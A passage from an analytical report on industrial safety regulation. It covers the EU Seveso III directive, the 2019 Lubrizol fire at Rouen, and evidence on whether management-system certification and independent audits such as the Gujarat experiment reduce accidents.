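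In March 2025 the CSB marked the twentieth anniversary of the explosion with its *Investigation Digest*, which connects Texas City with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. Toledo was one of the five refineries the Baker panel examined in 2007.

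## European chemical plants: the Seveso III Directive and the Rouen fire

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, is named after the Italian town of Seveso, where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Member states had to write the directive into their own laws by mid-2015.

Seveso III protects neighbours and the environment as well as workers. It is useful for comparing generic management systems with hazard-specific safety rules because it contains both. The directive is a law about major accidents, and it requires a management system with headings similar to those in ISO management standards.

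### Thresholds and the summation rule

Annex I of the directive lists 48 named substances and about twenty hazard categories, and gives two threshold quantities for nearly all of them. A site that reaches the smaller quantity is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the larger is an upper-tier establishment with more duties. For chlorine the thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes, so the firm from the first section, which holds sixty tonnes, would be in the upper tier.

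OSHA's threshold for chlorine is much lower, at about 0.7 tonnes, so a site with five tonnes would fall under the process safety standard in Texas but outside Seveso III in France. The European rule is wider in another respect, because it counts the most that is likely to be present anywhere on the site at one time, while OSHA counts the chemicals in one process. Moving half the chlorine to a tank at the far end of the site would not change the firm's Seveso tier.

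A site can also qualify by holding several substances, each below its own threshold. Under the summation rule, the operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold for a given tier and adds the results. If the total is 1 or more, the site is in that tier.

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of another toxic substance. The second substance is in the category that Annex I calls H2, which includes acute toxicity category 2 and has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes. The operator does the sum once for each tier:

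- Lower tier: 6/10 + 30/50 = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- Upper tier: 6/25 + 30/200 = 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.39

The first total is above 1 and the second is not, so this is a lower-tier site, although neither substance alone would have brought it under the directive. The site would reach the upper tier if it held 152 tonnes of the second substance along with the same 6 tonnes of chlorine.

The result depends heavily on how the EU classifies the second substance. If it were in acute toxicity category 1, its lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds would be 5 and 20 tonnes, and the 30 tonnes on site would put the plant in the upper tier even without the chlorine.

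Operators calculate the sum separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and hazards to aquatic life, and don't add the three totals together. A site that scores 0.9 on each is therefore outside the directive, while a site that scores 1.0 on one and zero on the others is inside it. Any threshold produces cases like this, but the advantage is that an operator and an inspector who agree on the stock list should reach the same answer.

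### The management system in Annex III

An operator covered by the directive must have a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out its aims for controlling major hazards, and must carry out that policy through a safety management system. Under Annex III, this system should include "the part of the general management system" that deals with structure, responsibilities, procedures and resources for preventing major accidents, so a company is expected to build on the system it already has. The safety management system must address seven subjects.

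| Element | What the operator has to cover |
|---|---|
| Organisation and personnel | Who manages major hazards at each level, their training, and the involvement of employees and subcontractors |
| Identification and evaluation of major hazards | Hazards in normal and abnormal operation, with their likelihood and severity |
| Operational control | Safe operation, maintenance, alarms, temporary stoppages, ageing equipment and corrosion |
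| Management of change | Modifications, and the design of new installations, processes and storage |
| Planning for emergencies | Foreseeable emergencies, tested plans, and training for everyone who works on the site |
| Monitoring performance | Whether the operator meets its own objectives, and how it reports and investigates accidents and near misses |
| Audit and review | Periodic assessment of the policy and the system, with a documented review by senior management |

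Nearly all these headings would fit in ISO 45001. The main difference is that the EU has already chosen the system's purpose. BP could aim its general system at everyday injuries, but under Annex III the operator monitors objectives from a policy on major accidents, so a falling injury rate would not show that the system worked.

Some of the detail is also specific to process plants. The chlorine firm would have to manage corrosion, and might therefore find the damp pipe that the invented tank rule in the first section did not cover. It would also have to report and investigate near misses, particularly those in which a protective measure failed. But Annex III says only that monitoring "could" include safety performance indicators, so a company may comply without counting its leaks or overdue tests. Like the OSHA standard, Annex III contains no technical limits.

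### The safety report and the authority's powers

An upper-tier operator must also write a safety report to show the authority that it has identified its major-accident hazards and controls them. The chlorine firm would have to explain in its report what could overfill the tank, how likely that is, how far the gas could travel and why the relief valve and scrubber are adequate. The authority can then disagree with the firm's argument about this particular tank, whereas an ISO auditor has little basis for doing so.

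The authority also uses information from upper-tier operators to prepare an external emergency plan for the surrounding area, and must review and test the plan at least every three years.

Under Article 20, authorities must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless they set other intervals based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Inspectors examine technical, organisational and managerial systems and must check that the safety report adequately reflects conditions on the site. The authority has four months to tell the operator what it found and what the operator must do. If it finds an important breach, it must inspect again within six months.

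Article 19 provides the strongest sanction. A member state must prohibit a site from operating if the operator's measures against major accidents are seriously deficient, for example because the operator has seriously failed to take the actions required in an inspection report. Because the prohibition is mandatory, an authority that finds such a deficiency isn't supposed to weigh it against local jobs, but someone still has to decide whether a deficiency is serious.

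### What an ISO certificate counts for

Annex III does not mention ISO or certification. A firm can reuse its ISO procedures for training, audits and corrective action, and will have less to write if they work well. But the certificate itself does not show compliance with any of the annex's seven elements.

Article 20 also does not entitle a certified firm to fewer inspections. An authority that departs from the yearly or three-yearly visits has to consider at least the site's potential impact on people and the environment and its record of compliance with the directive. Because the article says "at least", an authority could perhaps give a certificate some weight as well, but it could not use the certificate in place of either criterion.

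This division of work seems sensible. An inspector who finds well-kept training records at the chlorine firm can spend more of the day on the relief valve. The certifier's work saves the inspector time, and nobody has to trust the certifier's knowledge of chlorine.

### The 2025 implementation report

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) summarises what the 27 member states reported for 2019 to 2022. In 2022 the directive covered 11,059 sites, up from 10,836 in the same countries in 2018. About 43 per cent were in the upper tier, and Germany had a third of the total. Power generation, supply and distribution was the largest category of activity, with 15 per cent.

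Authorities inspected 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous period. The remaining sites had inspection programmes based on a hazard appraisal, which the directive allows, so the 65 per cent is not a compliance rate. In the lower tier, the share of sites inspected at least every three years rose from 65 to 86 per cent. Emergency planning was weaker. In 2022, authorities had not tested 21 per cent of the external plans within the past three years, and they mostly blamed the pandemic.

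Nine countries prohibited operation at 67 sites between them, or 0.6 per cent of the total. The other 18 countries reported no prohibitions. The figures don't show whether this is because their sites were better run or because their authorities were more reluctant to close them.

The Commission reports an average of fewer than 30 major accidents a year from 2005 to 2022, and 22 a year from 2019 to 2022. The second figure seems to be a mistake. The EU's accident database contains 87 published events for those four years, or about 22 a year, but 24 of them were near misses and one was classed as "other". The remaining 62 were major accidents, or about 15.5 a year.

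The correction makes the directive look better, but correcting for missing reports would make it look worse. The database leaves out accidents that are still under investigation, and a report typically appears between six months and two years after the event. The yearly counts of major accidents are 16, 16, 24 and then 6 for 2022, and some of that last drop is probably due to reports that had not yet appeared. The casualty figures are also uncertain, because the text gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries, while a chart of the same period adds up to 24 and 96.

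The Commission treats the accident data as evidence that Seveso III "significantly contributes" to keeping major accidents rare. In its press summary, *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), it goes a little further and says that installations now operate more safely. That may be true, but the figures can't show that the directive is the reason. Better equipment, the closure of old plants and lower output during the pandemic could all reduce accidents, and the report has no comparison group of similar sites outside the directive. The United Kingdom, which had about 8 per cent of all Seveso sites in 2018, also left the EU in 2020, during the second period.

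Even a clear fall in accidents would not show which part of the directive caused it, because the same law requires a site's management system, safety report and inspections. Comparing countries that inspect often with those that inspect less might help, but 62 accidents across 27 countries in four years are very few for such a comparison.

### The fire at Rouen

Lubrizol, an American company, makes engine oil additives at a plant about three kilometres from the centre of Rouen, in northern France. The nearest homes are a few dozen metres away. According to the official technical inquiry, *L'incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen* (Chevet, Homobono and colleagues, 2020), the plant had been in the upper tier since 2009, first under the previous Seveso directive. It qualified under the summation rule because of substances toxic to aquatic life.

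At 2:39 a.m. on 26 September 2019, a worker at a nearby waste-treatment firm saw flames about ten metres high coming from the boundary between Lubrizol's open-air storage yard and its neighbour NL Logistique's warehouse. When firefighters arrived about ten minutes later, the flames were more than 20 metres high. When the inquiry reported in February 2020, nobody knew what had started the fire or on which side of the boundary it began.

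The yard held about 1,700 intermediate bulk containers, each a 1,000-litre plastic tank in a metal cage. Near a fire, the heat pierces the plastic, and the oil runs out towards the flames, warms up and ignites. Vapour also collects in the top of the container and eventually explodes, releasing the remaining oil. Many of the metal drums fared better, and some kept their contents even after the heat had badly deformed them.

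Burning oil then ran downhill through open drains between the storage areas. Sprinklers protected one large building, A5, for more than an hour. At about 4:15 the plant's own water reserve ran out, the sprinklers stopped, and the whole building caught fire. About 9,500 tonnes of products burned across the two sites. It took 276 firefighters about twelve hours to bring the fire under control.

The fire killed nobody and caused no serious injuries. The smoke plume was 22 kilometres long, according to *Fire on two industrial sites with adjoining storage areas* (2021) by BARPI, the French environment ministry's accident analysis office. In the following weeks, 254 people sought emergency care for fire-related reasons, and nine were briefly hospitalised. Farmers lost 10 million litres of milk to precautionary restrictions.

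### What the safety report left out

Lubrizol's hazard study, the analytical part of its safety report, covered a fire that consumed all of building A5 but set this scenario aside as very improbable because of the sprinklers. On the night of the fire, officials still used the study's smoke estimate to decide which municipalities should shelter indoors.

The study did not consider a fire starting next to the plastic containers in the yard, but Chevet and colleagues found several ways this could happen. Forklift trucks that ran on bottled gas drove among the containers, and one could catch fire after a collision. The inquiry put the chance of a vehicle fire at about one in a thousand per year. The yard also contained some flammable liquids. A fire could also spread from NL Logistique. The study did not mention this possibility, although European rules require a Seveso site to take account of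 its neighbours.

The yard's only safeguard was a watchman's patrol. Lubrizol assumed that the patrol would detect one fire in ten, which the inquiry considered too optimistic. With so little protection, the chance of a major fire was about the same as the chance of any fire, roughly 1 in 1,000 per year. In its study, Lubrizol had estimated this chance at 2.3 in 10,000 for one of the outdoor storage areas.

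Much of the gap arose because the study treated connected events as independent. A storage fire needs a leak, enough heat to make the oil give off vapour, and something to ignite it. In three of its four analyses, the study used standard yearly values of one in a hundred for the heat and one in ten for the ignition. If the chance of a leak is also one in a hundred, multiplying the three gives one in a hundred thousand. But a burning forklift pierces the container, heats the oil and ignites it, so the chance of all three is the chance of a burning forklift. That is one in a thousand, a hundred times higher. The two reactor pumps with bearings from the same bad batch posed the same problem.

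The study's method also gave Lubrizol a reason to stop looking for further safety measures. French operators place each scenario on an official grid according to its probability and its severity for people outside the site. Once a scenario fell in the acceptable part of the grid, the analysis ended. According to the inquiry, nobody then proposed a surveillance camera, a fire detector in the yard, metal drums in place of plastic containers, or forklifts that could not start a fire. All of these were simple and fairly cheap. The part of the study on storage and utilities took up 900 megabytes, which probably made omissions harder to notice.

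This criticism gives some support to the generic approach. A hazard-specific rule with an acceptance grid can lead people to aim for an acceptable rating rather than keep reducing the risk. ISO's standards require a company to keep improving and set no level of risk as good enough, so a company that took this requirement seriously might have bought the camera.

### Rules that the site met

Lubrizol's water supply and drainage complied with French rules. The plant had about 2,000 cubic metres of water for firefighting, but fighting the fire took more than 20,000. The company had sized its reserve for a fire in building A5 that firefighters would put out quickly.

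It sized the containment for used water in much the same way. The calculation assumed that firefighters would extinguish the fire in 20 minutes and spray for two hours, and that a fifth of the stored liquid would escape. The required capacity came to 2,253 cubic metres, and Lubrizol had 2,374. Most of that capacity was in ditches and tanks on the far side of a pumping station. Early in the fire, staff cut that link to keep burning oil away from the production area. This was almost certainly the right decision, but it left less than 200 cubic metres available. Each of these figures was correct for the fire in the study, but the scenario was wrongly chosen and the equipment had been sized for it.

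A larger gap was in how the law classifies liquids. Seveso III counts a liquid as flammable if its flash point, the temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite, is below 60°C. Most of the oil at Rouen had a flash point above 93°C, so thousands of tonnes of it added nothing to the site's total for fire hazards. The plant was in the upper tier because its products could poison fish, not because of the fire hazard. Oil with such a high flash point is hard to light with a match, but once a fire has heated it, it can burn as fast as a flammable liquid.

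NL Logistique was outside the directive. Its warehouses dated from the 1950s, and French law let existing sites continue under older conditions when the rules became stricter. The company had never had to write a hazard study. It had smoke detectors but no sprinklers, no water reserve and nothing to contain a spill, and nobody was on the site on the night of the fire. About half of the roughly 8,000 tonnes in its warehouses belonged to Lubrizol. According to the inquiry, Lubrizol stored products there for convenience, and the inquiry doesn't suggest that it was avoiding the rules. But the directive's thresholds apply to each establishment separately, so the products at NL Logistique didn't count towards Lubrizol's total.

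### The inspectors and the certificates

Unlike Texas City, the Rouen site was not neglected. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, counted 39 inspections of Lubrizol since 2013, covering accident risks, emergency exercises, complaints about smells and other matters. Inspectors are supposed to compare the safety report with the site, and they would have seen forklifts, plastic containers and a neighbour's wall if they had walked through the yard. Chevet and colleagues suspected that some inspectors had the same trouble with connected events as the people who wrote the hazard study. They also thought that hazard studies had become too long for inspectors to review quickly.

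The plant also had management system certificates. On an undated page, Lubrizol lists ISO 9001 since 2003, ISO 14001 since 1997 and OHSAS 18001, a forerunner of ISO 45001, since 2009. DNV's *Management System Certificate* gives April 2018 as the first date of the present ISO 9001 certificate, which runs until April 2027 and covers the manufacture, packaging and delivery of additives. A fire disrupts delivery, but nobody would expect an ISO 9001 auditor to calculate how a plastic container behaves beside a burning forklift.

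ISO 14001 is the more relevant certificate, since the fire polluted the air and a dock on the Seine. If it was in force throughout, the plant had been working to improve its environmental performance for 22 years without putting a fire detector in the yard. This weakens the suggestion that a general duty to improve would have been enough. But the inquiry did not examine the certifiers' work, so we don't know whether an auditor ever raised the lack of a detector. We can say only that Lubrizol had general certificates, a Seveso management system, a safety report and frequent inspections, but none of them led anyone to deal with a fairly ordinary fire risk.

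The hazard-specific rules did make the fire less severe. While preparing a risk prevention plan for the area around the plant, approved in 2014, Lubrizol and the authorities had agreed to remove two tanks of liquefied petroleum gas. According to BARPI, these tanks were between Lubrizol and NL Logistique, close to where the fire later burned. Firefighters also knew the site well from emergency exercises. In less than an hour, they and the plant's staff moved a stock of phosphorus pentasulphide, which gives off toxic fumes when heated. Accident statistics show little of the harm that was prevented, so it would be unfair to judge Seveso III only by what it missed.

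### Proposals after the fire

The inquiry made 17 recommendations, most of which would make the French rules more specific. It proposed a separate legal category for large stocks of combustible liquids with high flash points. It also proposed a study of fire protection for plastic containers, which would lead to special requirements for storing them. Old sites that benefit from earlier conditions would need an expert assessment showing that they could continue without significant risk.

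Two of its ideas resemble certification. An outside expert would check whether each upper-tier operator had applied the hazard-study method properly, and the state would consider accrediting the consultants who write the studies. Unlike an ISO auditor, the expert would focus on the list of fire scenarios and on simple ways to reduce the risk. This could have caught the omission at Rouen, unless the expert had also underestimated these oils, as the inquiry found that operators, insurers and inspectors had.

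It also wanted a small, independent bureau to investigate industrial accidents, much like the US CSB. It was more doubtful about a Seveso safety authority modelled on the French nuclear regulator, noting that such a body would leave out more than 40,000 other classified industrial sites, including NL Logistique.

A Senate committee was harsher. L'Express' *Lubrizol : un rapport du Sénat dénonce les "manquements" de l'État* (2020) reports that in June 2020 it found "unacceptable blind spots" in the prevention of industrial risks. The environment minister had promised 50 per cent more inspections by 2022 without more staff, which the senators called unrealistic, according to 20 Minutes' *Des angles morts inacceptables dans la politique de prévention* (2020). Their criticism was reasonable, since the same number of inspectors can make 50 per cent more visits only by spending less time on each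 or giving up other work. Lubrizol had already had plenty of visits, but it lacked someone with the time and knowledge to question the hazard study.

The Rouen plant is still in the upper tier. The Inspection des installations classées (2025), the French industrial inspectorate, visited it on 15 October 2025 after giving the company six days' notice.

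## Whether certification and audits go with fewer accidents

Lubrizol's plant at Rouen held general management certificates for years before the fire, but one plant can't show whether certified sites usually have fewer accidents. To find out, researchers have to compare many certified and uncertified workplaces. Most researchers study ordinary injuries, which are common enough to count.

### Certified workplaces and injuries

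Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, so certified factories may already have been safer than others. Suppose injuries at a group of factories fell from 50 in the year before certification to 38 a few years later, a fall of 24 per cent, while injuries at similar factories without a certificate fell from 60 to 57, or 5 per cent. Certification can then account for a fall of about 20 per cent (0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80). Comparing only the later figures would overstate the effect, because the certified factories had a third fewer injuries but started with fewer too. Economists call the initial gap a selection effect and the comparison of changes difference-in-differences.

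Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, applied this method to OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. They combined certification records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. According to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, ten certifiers supplied details of just over 1,300 American certifications, and the Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year. That is only a sample of workplaces, so the survey can't cover every certified site. The analysis focused on roughly 300 of them, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*.

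Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared their records for several years before and after certification. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers estimated that certification itself reduced the total number of injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and the number that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

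The two findings are useful to different people. A buyer who wants a safe supplier can rely on the selection effect, even if the certificate changes nothing. A government considering compulsory certification needs the second finding, which may not carry over because it comes from firms that wanted the certificate. A firm that didn't want it might produce the paperwork and change little else.

Researchers can match workplaces only on what the data record. If a factory appoints a manager who cares about safety, and she both applies for the certificate and puts guards on the machines, researchers using this method will count the accidents prevented by the guards as an effect of the certificate. BSI, which sells certification, therefore goes too far in describing the research as conclusive proof that the standard works.

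A larger Danish study gives some reason to worry about this. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower than the non-adopters' two years before certification and 15 per cent lower three years after, so the gap barely changed. They also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

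Certification could still have reduced accidents among the Danish adopters. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the adopters may have improved while preparing for the certificate, so the standard may have caused some of the early gap. The estimates are also imprecise. If we treat the two figures for severe accidents as independent, their margins of error allow for a further fall of about 17 per cent after certification, or a rise of about the same size. A fall of 17 per cent would be fairly close to the American estimate.

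*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) also reports mixed results. It follows 1,680 firms in Ontario for 48 months after they joined a voluntary safety management programme, and compares them with similar firms that did not join. The evidence of an overall fall in injuries was limited. With COVID-19 claims excluded, the rate of injuries that led to lost working time fell by 19 per cent in manufacturing and 8 per cent in larger firms, relative to the comparison group. There was no such fall in construction, healthcare or smaller firms. These subgroup results need some caution, since a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will usually find one that improved. But it is plausible that a formal system helps a large factory more than a very small firm, where staff already talk to each other throughout the day.

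Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety improved after certification at 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. It improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one step quickly spreads to the next. Refineries fit this description, so the finding gives some support to generic standards. But sales growth, productivity and profits also improved, so the safety gains may have come from better managers who then sought certification, rather than from certification itself.

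ISO 9001 covers product quality, so it could affect injuries only indirectly, for example if a tidier production line is also safer. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied what happens to employees when a company adopts the standard, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, which complicates any comparison of injuries because failed companies drop out of the later figures. If struggling companies neglect maintenance before they close, the uncertified group loses some of its most dangerous workplaces and looks safer than it was.

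These studies leave little doubt that certified workplaces tend to have fewer injuries. They don't establish how much of the difference is due to certification, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none, at least in larger manufacturing firms.

### Chemical accidents and Responsible Care

Studies of Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, are more relevant to the accidents that Seveso III and the OSHA process safety standard are meant to prevent. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the programme in 1988, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and requires its members to take part. Members follow codes on safety and pollution, and since 2003 the programme has also included a management system based on the plan-do-check-act cycle. For years members audited themselves or reviewed each other. From 2005 the association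 required certification by an outside body, so researchers could compare the programme before and after.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied the early period, from 1988 to 2001, when there was no outside certification. They estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. There are several reasons to doubt this estimate.

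In the raw figures, however, members had more accidents than non-members. Slides for the same study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. The programme could still have reduced members' accidents if their plants were more dangerous to begin with, so the researchers had to estimate how many accidents members would have had outside it. For this they used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Firms that had to cut these pollutants by law could join at little extra cost, and the pollutants should have had no direct effect on accidents.

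The resulting model predicts that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants. It also predicts 6.70 accidents in a narrower category, process accidents and breaches of the programme's codes. At least one of these figures must be badly wrong, because the narrower category can't contain more accidents than the total. Both estimated reductions are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient test. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar plants, they estimated that the programme prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which is less than a quarter of the headline figure but easier to believe.

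Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, tested whether outside certification affected accidents. They compared member and non-member plants before and after 2005, controlling for earlier OSHA inspections and penalties. Their data cover 1,460 plants and 21,741 plant-years, with 150 accidents. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), uses a smaller sample of 10,315 observations and also finds no significant effect.

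The draft concludes that certification puts no independent pressure on members to improve safety, perhaps because they already have their own good reasons to avoid accidents. Its estimate is too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion. The standard error is 0.27, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.44 accidents per 100 plants to a rise of 0.62. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the estimate is consistent with certification having halved their accidents or increased them by three-quarters.

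Even this study provides little evidence about disasters. It counts accidents that employers had to report to OSHA because they killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. A fatal fall from a ladder counts as one accident, and so does an explosion that kills 15 people. A release that drifts into a town without badly hurting an employee may not count.

Responsible Care may also have affected how regulators treat its members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections than other plants, and possibly more lenient ones, although the overall probability of an inspection did not fall. Planning fewer inspections for members is sensible if membership is good evidence of safety, but otherwise regulators gain little by it. A systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents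 at work*, describes the effects of enforcement as fairly consistent, though small, so fewer visits could lead to more accidents.

### How many site-years a study of disasters would need

With 150 accidents, the draft study could not rule out a halving of the accident rate, and disasters are much rarer. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe happens once in 10,000 site-years, or once every ten years on average across 1,000 sites, and certification halves the risk. A researcher compares two groups of equal size that differ only in certification. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value, so the standard deviation of the difference between the two groups' counts is about the square root of the expected total.

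| Site-years in each group | Catastrophes expected without certification | Catastrophes expected with certification | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 470,000 | 47 | 23.5 | 8.4 |

With 100,000 site-years in each group, the expected difference is five catastrophes, but chance alone will often produce a difference of four. By the usual convention, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level. The expected difference must then be about 2.8 standard deviations. If *n* is the number of site-years in each group:

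0.00005 × *n* = 2.8 × √(0.00015 × *n*)

This gives an *n* of about 470,000 site-years per group, or 940,000 in total. If half of the European Union's 11,059 Seveso sites were certified and half were not, the study would take 85 years, and neither the technology nor the standard could change in that time. This also assumes that sites do not choose whether to be certified, and the comparison would be harder if they did.

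Ordinary injuries are much easier to study. If a typical workplace has four a year and certification prevents a fifth of them, the same formula gives a requirement of only about 90 site-years in each group. Real studies need more data because workplaces differ, but researchers can collect it.

A company's own record is even less informative. Suppose a company runs five refineries for 20 years without a catastrophe, and its directors therefore believe that their system works. Even if the true risk were 3 per cent per refinery per year, 300 times the risk in the example above, the company would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a record.

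Leaks, failed alarms and overfilled tanks are much more common than catastrophes, so researchers could count those instead. They would then have to show that certification reduces such events and that fewer of them means fewer catastrophes. Injuries are a poor substitute, because at Texas City the injury rate fell while leaks increased. A 20 per cent fall in injuries after certification therefore doesn't mean that explosions will also fall by 20 per cent.

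The same statistical problem applies to hazard-specific rules. Nobody could show by counting disasters that Seveso III or the nuclear quality rules had halved their number, so ISO standards are not unusual in lacking such proof. The case for a rule about relief valves rests mainly on engineering calculations, but a generic standard contains fewer claims that anyone can test that way.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

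Researchers can also test an audit directly by measuring the same thing as the auditor and comparing the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that did this with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

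Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. They assigned auditors at random to the plants in the new arrangement and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose figures came closest to these repeat readings earned more.

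To measure how honest audits were under the old arrangement, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance.

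The same audit firm reported more truthfully when the plant had neither chosen nor paid it, so better auditors don't explain the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit.

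Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as one package, so their experiment can't show how much each one mattered. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks could take a bribe no matter who assigned him, and an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has reason to be lenient even if someone checks a few of his readings. The researchers did find non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. Moving the auditor's fee into a central fund without the other changes might achieve much less than the package did.

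They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. The 29 per cent figure is no guide to how often ISO auditors in Europe or America file false reports. But Duflo and colleagues note that firms choose and pay their ISO 14001 auditors in the same way, and the experiment shows that this can corrupt an audit system even when auditors need a licence and can lose it. Accreditation of ISO certifiers is a similar check, so its existence alone isn't much reassurance. Its value depends on how often somebody repeats the auditor's work and what happens when the answers differ.

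A management system audit is in one respect harder to check than a pollution audit. A second engineer can measure the sulphur dioxide in a chimney again ten days later, but whether a hazard analysis is adequate is a matter of judgement, so a lenient auditor can always say he saw it differently.

A firm could still pay for its own audit. At the chlorine firm from the first section, an outside body could choose the auditor, the firm could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and a second team could arrive unannounced to repeat one audit in five. The second team would need something definite to check, such as the pressure at which the relief valve opens.

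## What the industrial cases share and where they differ

Disasters are probably too rare for researchers ever to show whether certification to a generic standard prevents them. A more practical test is to ask what the hazard-specific rules make people do, and whether the generic standard could make them do the same.

### Six functions

The rules for American reactors go well beyond quality assurance. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, added technical criteria to the licensing rules in its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, and applicants for a construction permit must explain how the design relates to its principal criteria. *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the applicant's safety analysis report to describe the quality assurance programme, so the NRC sees the management system and the engineering together. The NRC can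 later suspend or revoke the licence for cause. It also keeps at least two inspectors permanently at each plant, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study for the US National Academies.

The table compares the four cases and gives a verdict on the generic standard for each function.

| Function | US reactors | IAEA requirements | OSHA standard | Seveso III | Generic standard |
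|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A licence application; Appendix B then covers safety-related items | Any activity with radiation risks, once a state adopts the requirements | A threshold quantity in one process | A threshold quantity on the whole site, with two tiers | **Cannot:** the firm decides whether to adopt it and sets its scope |
| Who must analyse the hazard | The applicant, in a safety analysis report | The operating company, before commissioning | The employer's team, with an update every five years | The operator, with a safety report to the authority in the upper tier | **In part:** the firm must look for risks but chooses the method and the accidents |
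| Which technical limits are fixed | Design criteria and engineering codes | Design requirements such as the single failure criterion | Hardly any; the employer follows good engineering practice | None in the management annex; national rules add some | **Cannot** |
| How changes are controlled | Design-change control, and licence amendments for some changes | Analysis of any significant change, including reorganisations | Review of technical and procedural changes, but not staffing | Procedures for modifications and new installations | **Can**, if the firm has the technical information |
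| Who can refuse or stop operation | The NRC | The national regulator, but not the IAEA | Nobody has to approve a startup; OSHA penalises violations | The authority, which must prohibit operation if measures are seriously deficient | **Cannot:** a certifier can only withdraw the certificate |
| Who inspects | NRC inspectors; buyers audit suppliers | The national regulator, besides the company's own assessments | The employer audits itself; OSHA visits occasionally | The authority, normally every year in the upper tier | **In part:** auditors check the system more than the equipment |

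A generic standard is strongest on change control. ISO 45001 covers reorganisations, which OSHA's list leaves out. But whoever reviews a new filling pump still needs the relief valve's design calculation, which the firm has to keep on file because of the hazard-specific rule.

In each of the three functions that a generic standard cannot perform, an outsider decides something that the firm would otherwise decide for itself, such as how much protection is enough or whether the plant may run. A government could try to make a generic standard do this by requiring ISO 45001 certification at every site with more than ten tonnes of chlorine. That might be a good law, but the ten-tonne threshold would itself be a hazard-specific rule.

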